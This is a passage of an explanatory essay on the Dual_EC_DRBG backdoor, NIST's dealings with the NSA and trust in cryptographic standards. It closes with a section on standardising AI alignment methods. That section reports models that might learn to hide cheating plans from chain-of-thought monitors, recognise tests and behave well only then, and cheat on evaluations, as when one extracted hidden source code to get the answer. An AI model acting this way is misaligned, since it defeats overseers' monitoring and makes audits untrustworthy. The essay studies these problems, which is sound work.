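NIST did change the algorithm nine months later, in a way that helped an attacker. The standard lets software mix extra input, such as the time of day, into the state whenever it requests random numbers. In the 2006 version, the generator mixed this input into s after producing an output and before multiplying by P. An attacker could compute x(sP), but the generator didn't use that value. The attack usually failed unless the attacker saw more than 30 bytes from a single request.

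The March 2007 version added another state update at the end of each request. The generator therefore moves to x(sP), which the attacker can compute, before it mixes in the extra input. The attacker still has to guess that input, but this may be easy.

The official reason for the change was to stop someone who stole the generator's state from working out the random number it had just released. Bernstein and colleagues point out that mixing in new input immediately after each output would have achieved this with less computation and kept the attack from working. The official reason was still valid, since generators are supposed to protect earlier output if their state is stolen.

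### Publication and six more years of use

Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack in August 2007, in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. They said that whoever had chosen Q might know the secret number and that nobody outside could tell, but they explicitly did not accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. That November, Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and that it would not withdraw the algorithm.

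Most academic cryptographers assumed that this publicity had ended the use of Dual EC, but manufacturers continued to include it. By 2014 NIST counted more than 50 validated modules that implemented it. Many of those modules may never have used it, because a module can offer several generators. But RSA Security, which sold cryptographic software, had made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a library that other firms built into their own products.

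In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the cryptographer Matthew Green found RSA's response too unclear to count as a denial. He also noted that RSA could have chosen Dual EC innocently, since it was in a NIST standard.

The disclosures that ended its use had come three months earlier, on September 5, 2013, when the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and to influence standards. The *Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness two Microsoft researchers found in 2007. According to the same story, the memos called the effort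 to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse".

NIST reopened the standard for comment five days later, and before the end of the month it strongly recommended that people stop using Dual EC. On September 19, RSA Security told developers not to use Dual EC, its own default, and Green added that warning to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST published a draft without the algorithm on April 21, 2014 and the final revision on June 24, 2015, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, Bernstein and colleagues' web page on the case. NIST's warning came more than eight years after Certicom's patent application.

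### Whether the attack works on real software

Richard George, a senior NSA cryptographer until 2011, said in a May 2014 talk that an attack on the generator alone might fail against a complete product. He claimed that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and recover a real system's state, and that nobody had done it.

In fact, a team had posted exactly such a study the month before. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, took four cryptographic libraries that offered Dual EC and replaced the official points with ones whose secret they knew. They then ran each library as a TLS server and tried to recover its keys from the data it sent in the clear. Bernstein and colleagues, who took part, give the worst-case times on a 16-processor cluster:

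| Library and situation | Main unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 bits | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, attacker has an earlier connection | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection only | 34 bits | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), attacker knows the extra input | 16 bits | About 1 second |
| OpenSSL (repaired), attacker must guess the microsecond | 16 bits and up to a million times | 83 minutes |

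The differences come from small programming choices. A TLS server's nonce contains 28 random bytes, two fewer than a full Dual EC output, so an attacker who sees only the nonce has to guess 32 bits instead of 16. BSAFE for C sent 32 more bytes from the same stream just before the nonce, which gave the attacker a complete output. With about 1,000 processors, most of these attacks would take less than a minute.

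The attacker can run the attack on traffic recorded years earlier. Recovering a server's generator state may also expose its later connections with other people. If the server signs with DSA or its elliptic-curve version, a single predicted nonce reveals its long-term signing key, and the attacker can then impersonate the server.

The study also found that the certified version of OpenSSL failed its self-test whenever someone turned Dual EC on. Probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in that version, and the fault had passed validation unnoticed.

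A proposed addition to TLS would have made the attacks even easier. The Internet-Draft "Extended Random", written in 2008 by Eric Rescorla and the NSA's Margaret Salter, let each side send at least 32 random bytes instead of 28. That would have cut the attacker's work from about 2^31 trials to 2^15. The draft's stated reason was that the public random values should be twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that this would prevent, since a server with a working generator has a negligible chance of repeating a 28-byte value. The IETF never adopted the draft, but BSAFE supported it as an option.

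This evidence shows that someone who held the secret number could have used the official backdoor against the products that ran Dual EC, but it doesn't prove that anyone did.

### Juniper: someone changes the constant

Evidence of a real-world attack emerged two years later, though the attacker had not used the NSA's points. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and government agencies used these firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper warned that the code could let an attacker decrypt that traffic.

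Outside researchers compared versions of the software and found that the relevant change had replaced Dual EC's point Q with a different one, which had been in released versions since 2012. Whoever put it there presumably computed it from a secret number, as in the toy example.

Juniper had said in 2013 that ScreenOS used Dual EC but was safe because it used Juniper's own Q instead of the NSA's and passed the output through a second, unrelated generator. That second step would have defeated the attack, because the attacker would never have seen raw Dual EC output. But because of a programming error, the second generator never ran. ScreenOS therefore sent 32 bytes of raw Dual EC output in the nonce that opens a VPN connection, which was enough for Shumow and Ferguson's attack in 2007. The researchers installed a Q whose secret they knew and showed that they could decrypt VPN traffic by eavesdropping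 alone.

Nobody has established publicly who changed the constant, or how Juniper generated the original one. Juniper first put its old Q back, then said in January 2016 that it would remove Dual EC.

Felten argued in 2014 that the suspected weaknesses in NIST's standards also made users less secure against criminals and foreign intelligence services, so they could not be defended, as government backdoors sometimes are, on the grounds that only the government could use them. At Juniper, the algorithm was already in the product, and an intruder gained control of it by replacing one constant, without needing the NSA's secret or any new mathematics.

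### Whether it was deliberate

Whoever generated the official P and Q could undoubtedly have kept a number, d, that unlocks Dual EC. NIST says that the NSA's designers supplied the points, and the 2014 study shows that d would have worked against real software. It remains an inference that the NSA kept d and wanted the algorithm standardised for that reason. Publishing d would settle the matter, because anyone could multiply Q by it and see whether the result was P, but nobody has published it. The leaked documents describe the NSA's programme in general terms, and the first *Times* story didn't name Dual EC, though its description fits no other standard.

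George denies it. He told Physics World, in *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists*, that the NSA "has never attempted to put a backdoor in a NIST algorithm". He accepted that a relationship between P and Q exists, but said "we don't know what it is". He said he had been told that the points came from the system the agency uses to generate secret values for the US government. In his 2014 talk he said that the NSA wanted the algorithm in the standard for its own use, and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly.

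This could be true. A machine might have generated a random k, computed Q and erased k. Johnson's email and George's denial would then both be accurate. The Defense Department was already using the algorithm, so the agency had an ordinary reason to want it validated. The handling of Certicom's patent application also fits George's account. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department, which recommended in February 2006 against keeping it secret. One might expect an agency protecting a backdoor to object, but the reviewers may not have known about any backdoor, and a secrecy order could have drawn attention to it.

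But George's account leaves out that the NSA blocked public discussion of a verifiable Q, which would have taken almost no effort to generate and would have removed all suspicion. He said others were free to choose their own points, but the validation rule required the official ones. He also said nobody else would use the algorithm, yet Reuters reported that the agency had paid to make it the default in a commercial product. The uncorrected bias, the 2007 change and Extended Random each have an innocent explanation, but all of them helped an attacker who held the secret. These three should count for less than the other evidence, because critics were looking for suspicious details by then and would have paid less attention to any that pointed the other way.

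Johnson's email is the strongest evidence. He wrote it in 2004, before anyone had publicly accused the NSA of planting a backdoor, and described the agency suppressing the one precaution that would have ruled one out. Together with the reported payment and the leaked description of the programme, the email makes a deliberate backdoor much more likely than not.

Kostyuk and Landau treat the sabotage as an established fact, but the experts on the 2014 panel did not all go that far. Felten called a trapdoor created by the NSA "highly likely". Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by either agency in what NIST told the panel, but he found many failures of process. Bart Preneel of KU Leuven said that the NSA had, in some sense, misled NIST.

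Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, came close to an apology when he wrote in a journal of the American Mathematical Society that the failure to drop support for the algorithm was "regrettable", but he admitted nothing. The mathematician Peter Woit noted in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* that Wertheimer neither explained how the agency had chosen P and Q nor denied that they contained a backdoor.

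### The question NIST asked

Donna Dodson, NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser, told Physics World in 2014 that the agency had been unaware of any backdoor before September 2013 and "still doesn't know" whether one exists. Felten thought NIST had acted in good faith.

In the 2015 talk *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey acknowledged that the people writing the standard had known about the bias and the possible backdoor, and listed four reasons why Dual EC stayed in anyway. NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. The editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism. One committee member championed the algorithm and wanted existing products to comply with the standard. Finally, NIST managed the project loosely and kept poor records, which later made it hard to work out who had decided what.

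NIST staff told the panel that they had also asked the wrong question, which was whether they thought there was a trapdoor. Because they trusted the NSA, they concluded that there probably wasn't. The better question was whether NIST ought to standardise any algorithm that might contain one. NIST could have answered that in 2005 without knowing any NSA secrets, because Ferguson had already told X9 how the trapdoor would work.

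## Trust in standards after Dual_EC_DRBG

Withdrawing Dual EC disrupted users little, since the standard kept three other generators. The larger harm was to confidence in everything else NIST had published with the NSA's help. In the 2014 review that NIST commissioned, Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, wrote that few people may have used the algorithm but that the damage to the agency's credibility was considerable. Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) also describes this loss of reputation.

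A loss of confidence causes practical problems. Felten pointed out that federal agencies must follow NIST's standards, so if manufacturers stop following them, agencies can no longer buy ordinary products. Ellen Richey, who ran risk management at Visa, feared that countries would write their own standards and that payment systems would stop working together across borders.

### Seven reviewers, seven reports

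NIST's outside advisory committee chose seven experts to examine how the agency develops cryptographic standards. Each wrote a separate report because a US law on advisory bodies prevented them from issuing a joint one.

| Reviewer | Affiliation in 2014 | Distinctive advice |
|---|---|---|
| Vint Cerf | Google | Give the NSA no veto, and hire enough mathematicians to judge algorithms without it |
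| Edward Felten | Princeton University | Design standards so that a trapdoor is technically impossible |
| Steve Lipner | Microsoft | Allow no constants whose origin NIST cannot explain, and publish an evaluation of each new standard |
| Bart Preneel | KU Leuven | Record every NSA comment publicly, and write fewer standards |
| Ellen Richey | Visa | Manage the NSA's conflict of interest by formal rules, and pay for independent reviews |
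| Ron Rivest | MIT | Ask the NSA to disclose any weakness it knows of, and standardise two dissimilar schemes for each purpose |
| Fran Schrotter | American National Standards Institute | Write down the procedures, audit them and consider a right of appeal |

The advisory committee combined these into its own recommendations in July 2014. It wanted NIST to document its decisions openly, employ more cryptographers and hold open competitions where appropriate. It said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to assess and reject it. Rivest thought NIST had only a handful of cryptographers and should start with about 40, or two for each standard.

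The reviewers disagreed about how much NIST should rely on the NSA. Lipner thought it would be shortsighted not to use the NSA's expertise, and Felten noted that its advice had strengthened DES's S-boxes and the first version of the hash function SHA. Rivest wanted NIST to depend on the NSA much less and to put all communications between the two agencies about standards in writing. Lipner wanted NIST to take disputes with the NSA to the White House. Richey opposed appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's purely technical mission, and the history of DES suggests she had reason to worry.

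The panel could judge NIST's procedures, but it relied mostly on NIST's own account for the history of Dual EC, which seriously limited its review. The panel held two conference calls and one full-day meeting, which nobody from the NSA attended. The NSA had also not yet cleared its correspondence with NIST. Preneel therefore concluded that he could not tell whether the NSA had only manipulated the process or had also pressured NIST's staff.

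### What NIST changed

NIST had begun writing down its procedure before the panel met. It published a first draft in February 2014, a second in January 2015 and the final version in March 2016. NIST adopted Lipner's proposed principle of "global acceptability", meaning that users anywhere should be able to trust the standards. According to AFCEA's *NIST Releases Cryptographic Standards and Guideline Document*, NIST also acknowledges in the document that strong encryption can conflict with the aims of law enforcement and national security.

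NIST admitted to the panel that some NSA feedback had never entered the public record, and that standards did not always name NSA contributors because the names had to clear the NSA's pre-publication review. It said it now required every standard to acknowledge the NSA's contributions and authorship. This rule would have put the NSA's name on Dual EC, but it does less to expose NSA advice that leads NIST to choose one outside design over another, because the NSA may not have written any of the text.

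The formal agreement between NIST and the NSA had also given the NSA considerable power. Under the 1989 version, a joint working group reviewed planned techniques before the public saw them, to check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies couldn't settle a dispute within 60 days, either could refer it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not proceed until they resolved it. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto. The 2010 version dropped the dispute procedure but kept the review before publication.

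NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA is separate from that agreement, and NIST can't remove it. The panel traced the duty to a 2002 act. Preneel thought NIST would ideally no longer have to coordinate with the NSA, and Representative Alan Grayson proposed an amendment to end the requirement. The duty was still in force when NIST published its procedure in 2016, and Congress does not appear to have repealed it since.

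NIST also promised to review its older publications, and in 2021 it started a project to do so according to their age and any problems people had raised. The AES review that led to the 2023 reissue was part of that project. In the abstract of the procedure itself, NIST says it will review and update it every five years, but in May 2026 the document's publication history still listed only the March 2016 edition. NIST may have reviewed the text and found nothing to change, but the history records no such review.

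### Seeds that nobody can explain

Suspicion spread to NIST's elliptic curves, which protect far more traffic than Dual EC did. The NSA had generated all fifteen curves that NIST recommended in its digital signature standard.

Some of the fifteen curves have a special mathematical form, but the doubts concern those that NIST calls pseudorandom. To make one, the designer picks a number called a seed and puts it through the hash function SHA-1 to get a constant in the curve's equation. If the curve fails tests for known weaknesses, the designer tries another seed. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that a published seed leads to the published curve, and NIST has done so. But NIST does not know how the NSA chose the seeds or how many it tried.

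Felten explained how this could hide a trapdoor. Suppose the NSA knew of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million. It could not work backward from a weak curve to a seed, but it could try about a million seeds, keep one that produced a weak curve, and give that seed to NIST, and every public check would still succeed.

Dustin Moody of NIST told the panel that researchers knew of no class of weak curves large enough to make this practical. For NIST's 256-bit pseudorandom curve, the constant can take about 2^256 values, so a weakness found in one curve in a million would affect about 2^236 curves. Cryptographers have studied such curves intensively since the 1990s, and the weak families they have found are rare and easy to test for. They could have missed a family this large, but that seems unlikely. Preneel reported that most experts believed the curves had no backdoor.

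Rivest nevertheless wanted NIST to drop the recommended curves and tell users how to generate their own. Preneel saw another reason to avoid shared curves: an attacker who has broken one key can break others on the same curve with little extra work. NIST replied that common curves let products work together and give users choices that experts have already examined. As a compromise, Felten proposed generating new curves from random seeds in a public ceremony and allowing the old ones for compatibility.

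NIST did not follow his plan. In 2023 it approved signature schemes based on Curve25519 and Curve448 and kept its older 256-bit curve. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty of more than $12,000 for the origin of the old seeds, which an NSA mathematician had reportedly made by hashing English phrases. Finding the phrases wouldn't show how many others the NSA had tried.

### Verifiable constants and the room they leave

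Lipner's rule against unexplained constants reflected a wider demand. Critics of the NSA-designed Digital Signature Algorithm had warned in the early 1990s that whoever chose its large prime number could build in a weakness. Others disputed this, but Bernstein notes in *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards* that it later proved feasible. In 2016 researchers in France and the United States made a 1,024-bit prime that looked ordinary but had a hidden structure. They used that structure to solve in about two months a problem that would otherwise have been far beyond an academic group.

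Designers often answer this demand with "nothing up my sleeve" numbers. They derive a constant from something famous, such as the digits of π, so that nobody can suspect them of choosing it for a hidden purpose. The German group Brainpool generated its curves this way.

In 2014 Bernstein, Lange and six colleagues showed how much freedom a designer has in generating a standard elliptic curve, in a paper written as mock advice for a saboteur. The designer chooses a starting number (such as π, e, the square root of 2 or the cosine of 1), a hash function, a way to write the digits as bits, the order in which to generate the constants, and how to change the input when a curve fails a test. Each option is easy to defend. Ten such decisions with four reasonable options each give 4^10, or just over a million, innocent-looking procedures. A saboteur can run them all in private, look for a curve with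 the secret weakness, and publish only the procedure that produced it.

"How to Manipulate Curve Standards" shows how a saboteur could choose a plausible procedure that produces a weak curve, using a harmless property in place of the weakness. Starting from the cosine of 1, its example procedure generates a curve with the hexadecimal digits BADA55 in one of its constants. The paper estimates that a saboteur working within rules like Brainpool's could exploit a weakness that affects one curve in a million.

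Hashing a published string would have protected Dual EC despite this freedom, because a saboteur who tried a million strings would still not know the secret number behind any of the resulting points. The freedom does matter for curves. There the saboteur only has to recognise a weakness that some curves already have, so each extra option is another chance to find a weak curve.

The usual remedy is to fix strict criteria and choose the smallest number that meets them, or nearly the smallest, as Bernstein did for Curve25519. Critics then have only a few numbers to question instead of a possible million, but they can still dispute the criteria. Bernstein's work on manipulation also favours his own curve over its rivals, although anyone can rerun the search.

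### Simon and Speck at ISO

In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden stories, the NSA published two families of block ciphers, Simon and Speck. They were meant for small devices, such as sensors and radio tags, on which AES may be too slow or need too much circuit space. The United States proposed them to ISO, which had adopted Dual EC in 2005.

Neither Simon nor Speck, the NSA's two ciphers, has a constant that could hide a Dual EC-style trapdoor, and cryptographers had attacked only versions with fewer rounds. Yet delegates from several countries, including US allies, resisted standardizing them for about three years. Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel were among those who objected, and that the NSA had agreed to drop all but the strongest versions. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters that he did not trust the designers. Delegates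 also complained that the NSA had explained too little about its design choices. The NSA said it firmly believed the ciphers were secure. In April 2018 the delegates rejected the proposal.

This is probably the clearest sign of lost trust, because the ciphers were rejected even though no one had broken them. Another ISO committee did include both ciphers in standards for radio tags later that year. But Google, which had planned to use Speck to encrypt cheap Android phones, switched to a different design after objections, and the Linux developers removed Speck from their code.

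The delegates' distrust left small devices without a widely accepted cipher of this kind for several more years. NIST held an open contest to meet the same need, chose Ascon, from a mostly Austrian team, in 2023, and published the standard in 2025. Ascon, which had gone through public competition, met far less opposition than the designs another agency of the same government had offered for the same purpose.

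### Why NIST kept its position

After 2013, public and private organisations talked about developing their own cryptography. Kostyuk and Landau ask why no credible alternative had replaced NIST a decade later, even though NIST belongs to the same government as the agency that subverted its standard.

Part of their answer is NIST's record and role. NIST had cooperated with academic cryptographers for about fifteen years before the scandal, and afterward it withdrew its support for Dual EC within days and opened its process to outside review. It is also neither a regulator nor a security agency. The other part is that they examine European bodies and efforts outside government and conclude that none could replace NIST.

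They spoke to people on both sides, and they thank Bernstein and Lange as well as several NIST employees. Later events mostly support them. NIST's post-quantum contest attracted 278 submitters, the IETF built its new key exchange around the winner, and 3GPP waited for NIST's choice. Still, using a standard is weak evidence of trust in its publisher. Bernstein entered the contest while he was one of NIST's most persistent critics, and designers who stay out have no say in what everyone else will use.

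A reader commenting on Schneier's *On the Subversion of NIST by the NSA* (2022) objected that NIST keeps its position because only it can set federal standards, and called this an awful reason to trust anyone. The objection has some merit, since a company that sells to the US government has to implement NIST's algorithms anyway, and supporting another set means extra work.

The claim that there is no alternative also needs qualification. TLS 1.3 offers Bernstein's cipher ChaCha20 alongside AES, and browsers routinely use Curve25519. Neither came from NIST. They give internet users a fallback, though no organisation with NIST's money, staff and testing programme supports them.

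Kostyuk and Landau see two threats to the arrangement: the changing role of the United States in Europe and elsewhere, and the division of the internet into national networks. If either goes far enough, other countries may accept a less capable standards body in order to have their own.

### The dispute over the post-quantum records

Bernstein argues that NIST has not earned the trust it regained. His main complaint is that NIST promised an open post-quantum project but did not disclose the NSA's part in it until he raised the matter in July 2020. That September, NIST said the NSA's feedback "did not change any of our decisions". In October, NIST said it operated transparently and had "shown all our work".

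Bernstein had reason to want the documents themselves. When NIST proposed its Digital Signature Standard in 1991, a group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility requested the records and had to sue to get an answer. In 1992 the government acknowledged 142 pages from NIST and 1,138 from the NSA, and by his account the papers indicated that the NSA had dominated the design.

Bernstein began requesting records from NIST in September 2020. In March 2022 he asked for the project's full records, including records of any NIST meeting with the NSA that mentioned "quantum". He announced a lawsuit that August in the cr.yp.to blog post *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022), and NIST delivered its first records the next month. NIST told the court that it had found roughly 514,000 potentially relevant records, many of which might be duplicates, and that it expected to finish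 processing them by the end of 2023.

Some of the released files support his complaint. They included slides that NIST had marked "not for public distribution", according to Bernstein (2022). Bernstein (2023) also found an internal 2021 chart comparing Kyber with two rivals, Saber and NTRU. The chart wrongly listed Kyber as used in Google and Cloudflare's 2019 experiment, which had used NTRU and SIKE. NIST's choice may not have depended on the chart, but outsiders could have corrected the mistake before NIST chose Kyber if they had seen it. Bernstein has an interest in the dispute because he co-designed NTRU Prime, which also competed with Kyber.

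He reads too much into another document. On the page *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, he quotes an internal text in which NIST wrote that it "managed the PR and Reputational issues" in response to the Snowden stories. But an agency can care about its reputation and still make real changes, and the same passage also lists publishing the related work, renegotiating terms with the NSA and holding discussions with international partners.

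None of the records released by January 2023 came from the NSA. Bernstein said the same in a follow-up request, MuckRock's *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*, and added that NIST had missed the legal deadlines. So the released documents don't show whether the NSA steered the contest. NIST's statement that the feedback changed nothing may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the feedback. Preneel and Rivest had recommended in 2014 that NIST make this kind of communication public.

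Bernstein also describes how the NSA could benefit without saying anything to NIST. Faster submissions are generally weaker. The public has broken the weakest ones, and the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, can perhaps break a few more. If NIST then picks the fastest submission that nobody has publicly broken, it picks one that only the NSA can break. Bernstein hopes that reality isn't this simple, and there is no evidence that the NSA can break Kyber. But in that scenario, a complete record of every meeting between the two agencies would show nothing wrong, and users would have to rely on larger security margins or on hybrids.

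## What an alignment method must supply before it can be standardised

Bernstein and NIST could argue about a few bits of Kyber's security because Kyber's designers had supplied an exact algorithm, a stated target and an estimate of how much computation an attack would take. In September 2026 OpenAI urged the US Congress to adopt mandatory rules for the most advanced AI systems, including testing standards and independent assessments, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Such rules would have to refer to alignment methods, which are techniques for making an AI system pursue intended goals or for checking that it does. How much a standards body could do with an alignment method depends on what the method's developers can supply.

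### The cryptographer's checklist

NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* lists what each entrant in the post-quantum contest had to submit. The first four rows below come from that list. No designer can supply the item in the last row, but most of the standards described so far depended on it.

| Item | In the post-quantum contest | What it lets other people do |
|---|---|---|
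| Exact specification | Every operation and table, concrete parameters, and reasons for the important design choices | Build the same scheme, or attack it |
| Security definition | One of NIST's definitions for each set of parameters | Agree on what counts as a break |
| Numerical attack cost | The known attacks, with an estimate of the work each one needs | Compare schemes and watch a margin shrink |
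| Test data | Inputs with their correct outputs, and any random values fixed in advance | Check a product without trusting its maker |
| Users who need compatible products | Browsers, servers and phones that have to connect | Spread the standard without a law |

NIST also encouraged entrants to submit deliberately weak versions of their schemes and show how attacks worked on them. Cryptanalysts can complete an attack on a weak version and learn how the computation required grows with the parameters, whereas they can only estimate the computation needed to break the full-strength scheme.

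Three candidate alignment methods are developed enough to compare with this list: a rule about how developers train models, an audit that looks for unwanted behaviour, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Many current AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers. But training can make the text less useful for monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (often another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the reasoning and penalises plans to cheat, the model may learn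 to cheat without writing the plan down. Several developers therefore try to follow a simple rule that graders must not see the reasoning.

If a training method forbids graders from seeing the model's reasoning, engineers could specify that rule almost as exactly as a protocol. They would have to define which text counts as reasoning, decide whether a summary of it counts too, and cover every program that affects the score. To test compliance, an inspector could insert a random string into the reasoning in some training episodes and then search for it in everything the graders receive. Finding the string there would show that the rule had been broken, without anyone having to exercise judgement.

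Developers sometimes break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Anthropic's training of Claude Mythos. The same error had affected two earlier models, and nobody noticed for a long time. OpenAI found its own breaches only after building a scanner and running it over past training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

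It is much harder to say how much the rule improves safety. The rule protects monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets and code for measuring it, the closest thing the rule has to test data. The paper's metric multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

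OpenAI used this score to investigate its breach. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected training, and the grader's marks were about the same whether or not it saw the reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that reviewed the work before publication, agreed that the damage was probably small, but showed that this evidence could miss a rare effect. If a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, it would penalise 15 in every million attempts, since 1.5% of all attempts were affected. The monitorability score would not change, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal.

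To rule this out, outsiders would need to know how much training it takes to suppress such a habit, and how much training the model had. OpenAI's experiments on the first point covered other properties of the reasoning, and the company treats the amount of training as commercially sensitive. The reviewer also thought the reasoning could become unreliable in ways the rule doesn't cover, for example because developers train new models partly on the output of older ones. A certificate could confirm that a developer had kept graders away from the reasoning, but nobody could quantify the benefit, as cryptographers can for a longer key.

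### Testing for known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working with Anthropic, showed in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* how much of an audit people can already specify in writing. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and collected benchmarks for each, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. They then had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix one failure at a time in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried got about half an hour of training on one processor.

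For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark closes half the gap to 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

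The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. For each failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not refine their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the study shows that a benchmark can be exact enough to guide useful repairs for failures researchers already know about.

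It also shows how a method can pass a check despite making a model worse. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Every reported method passed, although the instruction-following score fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. With only 200 test prompts, the check could not reliably tell a drop of less than about 11 points from noise. A fall in all ten cases is unlikely to be noise, so the methods probably did make the models worse at following instructions.

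Chen and colleagues also checked the result with Petri, a more open-ended tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the response. For harmful requests, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help scores 8 to 10. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles. A standard built on Petri would have to name the exact version of each model, and the audit would change whenever one had to be replaced. Tests of a block cipher don't have this problem, because every correct implementation gives the same output for the same key and input.

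All of this covers only failures that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing tests had not captured. Good behaviour can also have a bad motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an AI agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. The paper's method tests for only one motive, the pursuit of reward, so an auditor still has to guess which motive to look for.

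### Why the measurements move

NIST can publish AES test values without compromising its tests, because its server can always generate fresh inputs, and a program that handles them correctly is computing AES. A model that does well on a published benchmark, however, may have memorised the answers.

Coding benchmarks can quickly become unreliable, even though a computer can run the code and check it. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, but abandoned it in February 2026 for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers examined 138 problems that one model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for instance, rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. Every leading model that OpenAI tested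 could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. By then the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. If so, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the whole set. The true share of broken tasks may be higher, because engineers reviewed only the 286 that an automated filter had flagged.

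A standards body could keep its questions secret, or use a tool like Petri to generate new ones for each audit. That would deal with memorised answers, but models can also recognise that they are being tested. According to OpenAI, this has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests. In one experiment, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a written rule against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that part of the drop might come from the model's growing ability to recognise tests.

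A simple model shows how much this matters. Say that an AI system misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't recognise a test, recognises a fraction g of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. An auditor who runs n tests and sees no misbehaviour can conclude with 95% confidence that

r ≤ 3 / (n(1 − g))

If a system passes 30,000 tests and recognises none of them as tests, its failure rate r is at most 1 in 10,000. If it recognises 90% of them, the same results show only that r is at most 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the results put no limit on r, however many tests the auditor runs. Nobody has a reliable way to measure g, the share of tests the system recognises.

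METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, ran into a related problem with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

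| Cheating attempts counted as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

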